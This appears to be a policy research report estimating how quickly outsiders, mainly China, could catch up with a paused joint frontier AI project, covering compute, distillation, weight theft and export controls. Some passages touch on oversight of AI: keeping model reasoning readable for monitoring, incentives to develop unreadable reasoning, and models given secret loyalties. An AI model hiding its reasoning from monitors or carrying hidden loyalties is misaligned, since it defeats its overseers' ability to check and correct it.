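In the discussion after AI Futures Project announced the plan, one participant preferred to restrict compute heavily while letting algorithms keep improving, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years. If compute requirements fell threefold each year, they would fall about 14-million-fold in 15 years, so the guess makes sense only if scarce compute drastically slows algorithmic progress.

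### Why efficiency protects a leader that keeps racing

Every efficiency gain has what Pilz and colleagues call an access effect: a given level of performance takes less investment, so more developers can reach it. It also has a performance effect, because a given investment yields more performance, so the developer with the most compute can achieve more than before.

Suppose the project can spend 10^28 FLOP a year on training, 79 times as much as the outsider, and the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year. After four years, the outsider can build what the project can build today. But if the project has kept training, its 10^28 FLOP a year then achieves what would take 8×10^29 FLOP with today's methods, so it is still ahead by a factor of 79. A racing leader often widens its lead, because its budget grows faster and it keeps its best methods to itself. For example,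 training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

A project that stops training no longer benefits from the performance effect, while everyone else still benefits from the access effect. Pilz and colleagues describe the same pattern at a "performance ceiling", a level beyond which more compute hardly helps. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, after which the leaders could barely improve while others caught up. A pause puts a ceiling on the project alone, so outsiders can go past it. In the example, the outsider catches up in roughly three to five years, including its own training run.

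Racing leaves the leader with something stronger by the time others get a dangerous capability, but they still get it. Pilz and colleagues think that lead can be enough protection in computer security, where a better model may find and fix flaws before a weaker one exploits them. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a much better model might not find a cure for what a weaker one designed.

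MIRI's governance team accepts that research outside a halt agreement would shrink the cluster needed for dangerous AI, but expects a state with little compute to need many years to offset the members' advantage. With 1,000 H100-equivalents and the same 10^28 FLOP target, the formula gives 6.1 years at the threefold rate but only 2.9 at the tenfold rate. The team's expectation of "many years" therefore depends on a halt slowing the rate, which is plausible because a halt would also reduce diffusion.

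### What a new paradigm would do

The formula assumes a smooth decline, and a fundamentally better way of building AI could invalidate it. Byrnes expects one, a successor to language models that doesn't depend on training data for its abilities and takes very little compute to train. A critic of Plan A similarly warned, in the discussion of the scenario, that researchers will probably publish a learning algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another participant replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress has depended on scale, so small labs are unlikely to find such an algorithm first.

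The reply is convincing for language models. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a scale-dependent invention can look unremarkable in a small experiment, so a small lab might find one and not recognize it. But the figure of about 90% comes mostly from the transformer, which was a change of paradigm, so the evidence for scale dependence is also evidence that progress comes in rare, large jumps. It is also weak evidence about any kind of AI that learns in some other way.

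In the formula, a one-time jump of J divides R by J. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer was worth a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. The 10,000-chip outsider is short by a factor of 79, so another invention of that size would remove almost the entire wait at once if it worked equally well at the outsider's scale. No count of chips protects a project against this, so it belongs in the plan as a separate risk rather than as a slightly higher value of g.

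### When AI does the research

All the measured rates come from research that people mostly did themselves, and this is changing. In November 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR published an assessment of how much AI has accelerated research at Anthropic. According to Globaia, METR estimates that progress there has about doubled, but concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than it should. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports a similar shift at OpenAI, where the share of working days on which people on the team building the coding tool Codex completed very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2% to 8% in a year.

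If the pace of algorithmic progress doubled, g would be squared. A threefold yearly fall would become ninefold, a tenfold fall would become a hundredfold, and every waiting time in the table would halve. An outsider wouldn't automatically get that speedup, because METR's estimate is for a company with some of the best models and a great many chips. The outsider has to use whatever models it can get, and the AIs doing its research need the same chips as its training runs. Giving those AIs half of its 10,000 chips would add about eight months to its wait at the threefold rate, so they would have to speed up its research noticeably to make up for that delay.

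Fully automating AI research could change the rate far more. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* finds that AI able to do all of AI research might produce dramatically better systems within months, without any new chips. It argues that there are plausible ways around two obstacles, the limited number of experiments that fixed compute allows and the months that each training run takes. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about data. Patel and Han's result is consistent with this, since automated researchers could improve a text collection by trial and error.

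Epoch AI is more doubtful. Whether progress feeds on itself depends on whether doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles efficiency, and existing estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Epoch AI's higher figure for recent progress makes an explosion look more likely, but scale dependence makes it look less likely, because some of the gains that those estimates credit to researchers came from bigger training runs. In another report, from July 2026, Epoch AI adds that millions of virtual researchers may have trouble dividing up the work and combining the results.

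Epoch AI's review still gives about a 15% chance to something like a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in a single year once AI research is automated. At that rate, an outsider with 10,000 chips would close its 79-fold gap in less than five months. The formula's waiting times therefore hold only until the outsider has AI that can do the research for it.

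## Finding out what outsiders can copy from the project

Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI and Anthropic, now two of Google's main rivals, built their models on it. Readers of a published paper can skip the failed experiments that led to the result, but they still need chips, engineers and data. A footnote in *AI 2040* distinguishes algorithmic progress that spreads easily, such as new model designs, from progress that doesn't, such as huge libraries of practice tasks, software tuned to particular chips and methods that help only in very large training runs.

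A project that published nothing would still show its rivals what is possible. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and hid most of the reasoning. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works in a similar way. Because OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked, DeepSeek could use its chips on it with less risk of wasting them. However, American agencies accuse DeepSeek of also training R1 on American models' outputs, so the episode is imperfect evidence.

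The project could hide what is possible only by hiding the capability itself, and its members could then make little use of it. Hiding it also gives outsiders a reason to steal it. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a congressional commission, Lohn (2026) pointed out that outsiders could not try Anthropic's Mythos, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do.

### How distillation works

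Outsiders can use distillation to copy some of what published papers leave out. A developer sends many requests to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four ways to do this. The stronger model can write new training examples, reveal its chain of thought (the step-by-step reasoning that many American developers hide), clean up existing training data, or grade the weaker model's attempts at practice tasks. Grading is valuable because it gets harder as the tasks do. Almost any model can check a sum, but only a very good one can tell whether a large program still has all its features after translation into another programming language.

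The copier saves research time, expert labor and some computing, since the stronger model's owner runs the chips that produce the answers. It still needs its own chips to train on those answers and to run the finished model. It doesn't learn how the stronger model was built, and it can't distill an ability it has no access to.

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

According to Just Security, Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even at $20 per million tokens, 400 billion would cost only $8 million.

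CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to teach R1 to imitate good answers, and concludes that each company's share would be orders of magnitude larger. If the total were split evenly, each share would be only 8 to 21 times as large, or about one order of magnitude. That is still a lot of training data, and it covers only the campaigns that Anthropic caught.

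The US government went further in September, when NSA, CISA and the FBI named those three companies plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and said it significantly shortened development and cut costs, but their summary gives no figure for either saving. They also wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies noted that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out what the company spent on distilled data.

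The agencies also allege that Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, as CyberScoop reports in *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. If so, Moonshot worked quickly, because Fable 5 came out so late that it could have influenced only the last weeks of Kimi K3's training. Similarly, when Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

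Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's Ministry of Commerce called the US distillation allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. The technique is common, and the American companies making the accusations compete with the companies they accuse. But a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' outputs, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

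There is therefore strong evidence that distillation happens on a large scale, but only weak evidence of how much it helps. CNAS argues that well-run companies in a highly competitive market wouldn't put so much effort into something that didn't help. That is a persuasive argument that distillation helps, but it doesn't show by how much. To measure the benefit directly, analysts would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. They have neither the model nor the data, and the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

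Comparing finished models doesn't show what outsiders can copy either. Chinese models come close to American ones on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, but lag on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. CNAS acknowledges that this could be either because programming is easier to distill or because Chinese companies care more about programming.

Z.AI planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but didn't. An unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) blames this partly on better safeguards against distillation. Z.AI then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but new American limits on computing threatened a further delay. If the source is right, Z.AI was counting on distilled data, and losing some of it delayed the model by a month or two. But Z.AI also released GLM-5.4 that same week, and it says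 a new design lets that model match others three or four times its size. A developer that can do this has substantial research of its own. The diffusion share in the catch-up formula is still a guess, and nobody can yet replace it with a measurement.

### What stopping distillation would cost

A distiller can spread its requests over OpenAI's own service, Microsoft's cloud and Amazon's, so each company sees only some of them. Amazon promises its customers not to show their requests to model developers, and American companies worry that sharing warning signs with one another might break antitrust or privacy law. Chinese resellers called transfer stations also mix distillation requests with ordinary customers' questions. CNAS found one that lists the cost of banned accounts among its normal business expenses.

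A joint project could remove part of this problem. If it were the only frontier developer and ran its models on its own servers, it would see every request in one place, but it would still struggle to tell who sent each one.

Stronger defenses make the models worse for honest users. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic now restricts users' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation. The three American agencies suggest quietly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would unknowingly get worse answers.

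The surest defense is to keep the best models from the public, but then the project would lose revenue and have less to offer the outsiders it wants to keep cooperative. As a compromise, AI Futures Project's Plan A would let the public use frontier models, but only ones that are bad at AI research. Such models may be hard to make, because AI research consists largely of programming and mathematics, which customers also want models to do well.

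### Stolen weights and stolen methods

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the finished model without having to train it, but still needs chips to run it and doesn't learn how to build its successor. Lohn compares this to stealing the blueprints for a machine that prints the most advanced chips. The blueprints are of limited use without engineers who have spent decades learning to keep such a machine running. He warns that this protection is weakening because companies now write down much more of what their staff know so that AI agents can use it.

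Little is publicly known about such thefts. In 2024, the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In spring 2026, source code for Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code leaked, exposing one of the company's defenses against distillation, a routine for poisoning models that tried to copy the product. Lohn's testimony covers smuggled chips, recruited experts and distilled models but cites no theft of frontier weights. Thieves and victims both have reasons to keep quiet, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence that none has happened.

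Weights are easier to guard than methods because they are so large. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to Plan A, would limit everything that leaves a research data center to about one megabyte a second. A model with three trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take 35 days to get out even if it used the whole connection. A researcher can memorize a new model design, so the project would have to control people to keep it secret. The plan's strictest option forbids researchers and auditors to leave the site or communicate with anyone outside.

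This would be especially difficult for a joint project. Its researchers and inspectors come from several governments, and according to the plan, people who regularly go in and out will probably report most of the algorithms to their own governments. Each government could then pass them to a secret program at home.

### Why Plan A publishes the research

Plan A accepts that algorithms will leak and publishes them. Under "total research transparency", anyone can read the code and the results of frontier experiments, and anyone can pay to run experiments on the same computers. Only the weights, much of the training data and a few other sensitive items stay secret. Plan A compares this with three more restrictive arrangements and estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak under each. It describes the estimates as very rough and says they were not made by security experts.

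The last column below shows what the estimates would mean if the project's algorithms became 100 times as efficient, with each percentage taken as a share of the improvement on a logarithmic scale.

| Arrangement | Who sees the research | Share that leaks | Secret program's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | 67% | 22-fold |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors, who can go home; others may get redacted reports | 47% | 9-fold |
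| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors, who must stay on site | 14% | 2-fold |
| Shutdown | Nobody, because large-scale research stops | – | – |

The outsider with 10,000 chips in the previous section was short of a dangerous capability by a factor of 79. A 22-fold gain would reduce that shortfall to a factor of less than four.

If the project used 100 times as many chips instead of improving its algorithms, the secret program would gain nothing. Plan A therefore steers companies toward bigger training runs and away from better algorithms. *Additional research for Plan A* states, "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't".

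They accept the leaks for several reasons, most importantly that they fear bad regulation more than secret programs. Two governments would have to decide which kinds of AI are too dangerous to build. If the research is secret, the only experts who know enough to advise them work for the companies they regulate. Publishing it lets academics and rival companies find mistakes in a safety case, which is a developer's argument that its model is safe enough. Openness also makes it harder to hide a forbidden training run or to give a model secret loyalties.

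Openness could also reduce the pressure to race. Many researchers want AI to keep reasoning in readable text so that people can monitor it. But each company has an incentive to explore unreadable reasoning in case a competitor does so first. If all research were public, a company would see any serious attempt by a competitor, and would gain little from its own because competitors could copy the result immediately.

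That reassurance doesn't extend to secret programs, which can read everything and publish nothing.

### Whether openness helps secret programs too much

One of the plan's own examples supports its critics. In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 on continual learning, which would let an AI pick up new skills on the job. The results are immediately public, and AI Futures Project concedes that they would be "a huge gift" to any covert project. The American and Chinese presidents argue, threaten each other and then agree on a ban. By then, researchers in a secret program have read about the method. Because their program ignores the ban, it may be the only developer using the method.

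A critic in the discussion of the scenario wants to penalize any spread of new AI methods and limit access to researchers with security clearances. American and Chinese officials would also work in each other's laboratories. Another participant pointed out that both governments would still know about any breakthrough, and they are the two parties most capable of running a large secret program. Restricting publication would keep the method from small outsiders, but it would not remove the largest danger, which is a secret program run by one of these governments.

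The main reply in defense of Plan A is that the best protection is not to make dangerous discoveries. The plan limits algorithmic research directly, and open publication removes much of the profit from it. One author was willing to consider tighter secrecy if it became politically possible, but worried that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks.

The reply is reasonable if the limits on research hold and secret programs are small. It doesn't cover an accidental discovery, or one that works well on few chips, because nobody can withdraw a published method. Secrecy would at least delay the spread of such a method, though according to the plan, a project probably couldn't keep its algorithms from a determined state.

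Plan A also includes both great powers, which leaves secret programs with few chips, an advantage that many joint projects would lack. If a Western project left China out, a rival with a large and openly held stock of chips could use each published method immediately, so the project would have much more reason to keep its methods secret. It could still publish test results and let outside experts examine its models. But a safety case often depends on how developers trained the model, and the more of that the project withholds, the more outsiders have to take its safety on trust.

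## Assessing a rival great power left outside

China could begin a training run now for a capability that a smaller outsider would need years to reach, if Beijing gathered the country's chips into one program. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Each has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, so at 40% utilization they could together perform about 9×10^27 FLOP in a year. The outsider with 10,000 chips would wait four years for a capability that takes 10^28 FLOP today, assuming the requirement fell threefold a year. A US-led project without China therefore has to estimate how fast China would move, which depends on chips, electricity, money, talent and access to data centers abroad.

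### Chips and electricity

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its expected output is about 880,000 H100-equivalents against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4%. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of an H100, less than the older 910C. Taiwan's TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's processors. Huawei now relies more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, and it probably shrank the 950's processor so that SMIC could make it with fewer defects.

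The tightest bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. About two fifths of Huawei's 2026 computing output depends on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese-made HBM alone, Huawei would produce just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output.

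Chinese memory factories are expanding quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory should rise from 2.7-fold to 9-fold over the same period, so the total gap would shrink only from about 200-fold to 100-fold. On optimistic assumptions, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, half to three quarters of what Nvidia makes today.

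The gap is also visible at single sites. Cottier and Bye estimated the power capacity of Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, from satellite images of its rooftop cooling equipment. They then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips it probably holds, and estimated its computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That makes Horinger one of the largest sites in China, but it has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At 40% utilization, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take almost a year at Horinger and less than four weeks at Colossus 2.

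Huawei's Horinger site suggests that, for now, China's AI computing is limited more by chips than by electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's power supply for computing at 170 megawatts. Matching Colossus 2 with the same chips would take about 2.4 gigawatts, 14 times as much, which China could probably supply. It would also take 1.6 million chips, more than Huawei will make this year. Heffernan (2026), in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, nevertheless expects electricity to decide the contest, and China uses more than twice as much of it as the United States.

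Electricity may matter more later. One participant in *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, an online discussion of a Huawei server system, sees a serious chance that China will overtake the United States after 2030. By then China might have its own extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and the United States might be short of power. Epoch AI also thinks Chinese lithography machines are unlikely before 2030, so the two views conflict less than they seem to. A project that hopes to stay careful through the 2030s can't assume China's chip shortage will last that long.

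### Money, talent and rented chips

The same participant estimates that American companies invest four to five times as much as Chinese ones and get about twice as much computing for each dollar. That implies an eightfold to tenfold American advantage in computing. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also puts the advantage at about tenfold, and growing.

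TIME reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. Chan testified to a congressional committee that Chinese companies were short of both money and chips. Beijing could fix a shortage of money much faster than a shortage of chips.

China comes closest to the United States in talent. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which argues for tighter chip controls, concedes that Chinese labs have world-class researchers. Rogelberg's *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (2026) cites a finding from Stanford's 2026 AI report that the flow of tech experts to the United States is slowing to a trickle. But researchers need chips to test their ideas, which is one reason the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives talent less weight than compute.

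Chinese companies have eased their chip shortage by renting American chips abroad. American law restricted the sale of chips but not their use over the internet, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their best models in Southeast Asia. In November 2026, BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, issued a rule to close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a license for advanced chips in any data center that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the customer is American-owned.

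Within days, the rule led Moonshot to give up a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to foreign computing.

Longer intervals between releases increase the average lag even if each new model is no further behind at release than the last, because a company's best model falls another month behind every month until the next one comes out. If Moonshot were three months behind at each release, its average lag would be six months with half-yearly releases and nine with yearly ones. Releases by other Chinese companies would fill some of the gaps, unless those companies lost their foreign chips too.

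So far, the chip shortage is easiest to see in the limits companies place on customers. In July, Moonshot suspended new subscriptions soon after releasing Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). In November, DeepSeek capped daily use and cut off long conversations for people who don't pay (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*). Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). A company that limits customer use can keep training models, so the shortage may take months to show up in their quality.

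### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the American lead in 2026 range from almost nothing to nine months. Rogelberg reports Stanford's conclusion that China has nearly erased it. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the lead at up to nine months. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter essay on the November restrictions, describes the lead as growing from between three and six months to nine months.

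| Estimate | American lead | What it is based on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, April | 2 months | Tests that DeepSeek chose for its own V4 model |
| CAISI, April | 8 months | Tests of V4 that CAISI chose beforehand, some of them private |
| Anthropic, May | "At least several months" | Existing estimates, which Anthropic calls uncertain |
| AI Futures Project | 4–8 months | Judgment |
| Parekh, November | 3–6 months, growing to 9 | Expected effect of the new restrictions |
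| Ahmed, November | Up to 9 months | Expected effect of the new restrictions |

The two nine-month figures are forecasts, so they don't contradict a lower measurement from the spring. CAISI's eight-month figure is the most careful measurement, but it describes one company's model in April. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, wrote in July that Kimi K3 was approaching the best American systems, although it was well behind in government hacking tests. Four to eight months remains a reasonable range for planning.

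The lag between two sides' models also does not show how many copies each side can run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that if two countries have equally good models, the one with ten times the compute can use ten times as many AI workers. Once AI does much of the research, that advantage will affect how fast each side improves.

The compute gap also allows a rough estimate of how much China relies on diffusion. Suppose China has a tenth of the American compute and stays six months behind. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan's model assumes, the United States had half its present compute when it was at China's current level. China is therefore doing the same research with a fifth of the compute the United States used. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so China's own work would supply about 45% of the progress it needs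 to keep pace, and diffusion would have to supply the other 55%. Under the catch-up formula, China would then catch up in 8.7 months if the leader halted.

If China's disadvantage were 25-fold, like the gap between Huawei's output and Nvidia's, diffusion's share would be 72% and catch-up would take 10.6 months. Both catch-up times are shorter than the one year that AI Futures Project estimated by judgment. They assume that researchers on both sides are equally productive and that the square-root rule is right, but there is little evidence for either assumption. Still, this method has the advantage of not assuming the catch-up time it is supposed to explain.

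### Whether the gap will widen or close

Anthropic describes two futures. In one, the United States and its allies tighten chip controls and stop distillation, and by 2028 American models are one to two years ahead and their lead is growing. In the other, Chinese companies keep smuggling and renting chips and copying American models, and they trail by only a few months.

The argument for the first future is that compute produces better methods as well as bigger models. Researchers and AI systems that do research both need chips, so an advantage in compute would compound. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls, but the mechanism is sound, and evidence that many algorithmic gains appear only at large scale supports it.

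A wide gap also depends on American policy. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Export rules that Washington announced in January 2026 could have allowed sales of 890,000, according to TIME. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so 890,000 of them would still match Huawei's entire output for the year. A joint project would have to last through several American administrations, any of which could loosen the controls.

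(CFR's further claim, that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output, is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures. A hundredfold increase on those would put Huawei far ahead of Nvidia's present output.)

People who expect the gap to close point to efficiency and Chinese chips. Chan told Congress that Chinese labs focus on getting more performance from limited compute, and Kimi K3 is their most impressive result so far. That evidence is disputed because American officials accuse its developer, Moonshot, of distilling American models and using restricted Nvidia hardware. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train some. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the most ambitious example, the delivery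 company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-weight model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but never completed a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's software could improve quickly as more Chinese labs have to use it and report its faults. For now, those labs prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

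The gap will probably widen until about 2030, provided the controls hold. American companies can use most of the efficiency gains that Chinese companies publish and apply them to ten times as many chips. A joint project that paused would lose that advantage.

Even the one-to-two-year lead in Anthropic's favorable scenario might not allow a pause much longer than the lead itself. Without distillation, China would rely mostly on its own research, which an American halt wouldn't slow.

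### What exclusion does to Beijing's motive

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn of a security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind. They expect it to be intense in AI because the first country to build superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over the others. A large allied project could easily set it off. Forethought's version would move fast early so that it could slow down later. Chinese officials would see the fast progress years before any slowdown and have little reason to trust a promise of one.

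Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. JPMorganChase similarly describes the United States as betting on the most capable models and China as betting on adoption, scale and AI in physical systems. But Chan attributes China's priorities partly to its shortage of chips and capital. China's behavior while it is short of chips is weak evidence of what it would do if it had more of them, or if an American-led project frightened it.

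China's technological ambitions predate the chip controls. In 2017 its government set the goal of a "world-leading" AI industry by 2030, according to Futurism, and the industrial plan Made in China 2025 came even earlier. Anthropic argues that the controls did not create China's drive for self-sufficiency, citing its early investment in chips. The dates support this, but they don't show whether the controls strengthened that drive. Anthropic puts Beijing's spending on AI and semiconductors at tens of billions of dollars, while American companies spend hundreds of billions on data centers. That pattern is more consistent with a government that wants a strong industry of its own than with one already racing for superintelligence at any cost.

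A sudden American advance could change this. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst complained that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. One analyst's alarm is not government policy, but a successful joint project would cause such alarm many times.

If Beijing decided to race, it couldn't quickly buy many more chips, but it could redirect chips from other uses. The 910C chips that Huawei had sold by March amount to about 690,000 H100-equivalents, more than eight times what Horinger has in operation. They belong to many customers, who also use them for work other than frontier research.

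Under the catch-up formula, with the six-month lead and tenfold compute gap used above, the project could halt for 8.7 months before China caught up. That would fall to 6.8 months if Beijing doubled the compute it gave to frontier research on the day of the halt, and to 5.2 months if it quadrupled it. Controls that halved China's research compute would raise the catch-up time to 11 months. But if the controls also provoked Beijing into doubling the share of its compute that goes to frontier research, the catch-up time would return to 8.7 months.

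Anthropic, by contrast, argues that China will be most willing to cooperate on safety when the United States is far ahead. It offers little evidence for this, but it could be right if the lead were so large that Beijing gave up on closing it. A lead of six months or a year is more likely to frighten Beijing than to discourage it, because China could still hope to catch up.

### If the United States stayed out

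Other countries might form a project without the United States, as several European ones are doing on a small scale with EFAI. Its initial funding of just over €1 billion is less than a fifth of the $6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates Horinger alone cost. Even if China joined such a project and contributed all its chips, the project would have perhaps a tenth of the American compute, plus whatever the other members could add. It would start behind the frontier, so it would have no lead that allowed it to be cautious. If it went slowly, American companies would continue at their own pace.

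Excluding the United States would probably change its motives less than excluding China would change China's, because Washington already describes AI as a race. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as writing that whoever wins AI wins. American companies could also keep building AI without any new government decision.

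The members' best leverage would be the chip supply chain. American designers depend on factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea and lithography machines from the Netherlands. A project that included those countries could threaten to slow American AI development. Of EFAI's founders, only the Netherlands could do that. But the United States could retaliate by withholding chips that the project needs. The November rule already requires licenses for shipments to Singapore and Brazil, though neither is under an American arms embargo, and Washington could add the project's members to the list.

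## Assessing mid-sized and sanctioned states

No country besides the United States and China is likely to reach the frontier alone in the next few years. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. All other countries shared the remaining 18%, and American companies operate part of that.

A state that could never win a race might still catch up with a project that has paused. A model can also be dangerous in the wrong hands long before it matches the project's best.

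### What a frontier attempt takes

A state that wanted to reach the frontier alone would need six things:

1. Money for research. By July 2026 the most expensive known training run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*. The final run is the smaller part of the bill. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that such runs made up only 10 to 23% of research computing costs at OpenAI and two Chinese companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, though that includes serving customers.
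2. A data center. A one-gigawatt site costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. It holds roughly 500,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, each worth about 2.5 H100s, so an H100-equivalent costs about $30,000 with its share of the building.
3. Permission to buy chips, which for the best ones usually means an American license.
4. Electricity, soon. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, estimate that a large data center takes 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany.
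5. Researchers who have trained large models before. Meta had plenty of chips and data and still struggled to reach the frontier.
6. If the United States refuses a license, a way around the controls. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two leading supercomputers.

Delay does the most damage because the largest sites are growing so quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, a German site designed to match today's record would open when the record was 64 times higher. Even if the doubling time were twice as long, the record would be eight times the site's capacity.

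Cheap electricity lowers the cost of AI computing less than governments hope. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, modeled 85 countries and found that the cost of producing AI computing differs by only 12 to 20% between them. Hardware makes up most of that cost, and its price is about the same everywhere.

Power supply is also the easiest item for an observer to check. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build and shows up in permits and satellite images. A country without one under construction will not match the frontier within two years, even if that is a goal of its AI strategy.

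### France, South Korea, Japan and India

France has the best model made outside the United States and China, according to an October ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (Downing, 2026, *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). The model, Mistral's Large 4, ranked behind open-weight models from Xiaomi, Z.AI, Moonshot and DeepSeek. The best Chinese models are roughly four to eight months behind American ones, so Large 4 must be further behind than that. None of the models Artificial Analysis had tested from the other countries in this section was as good as Large 4.

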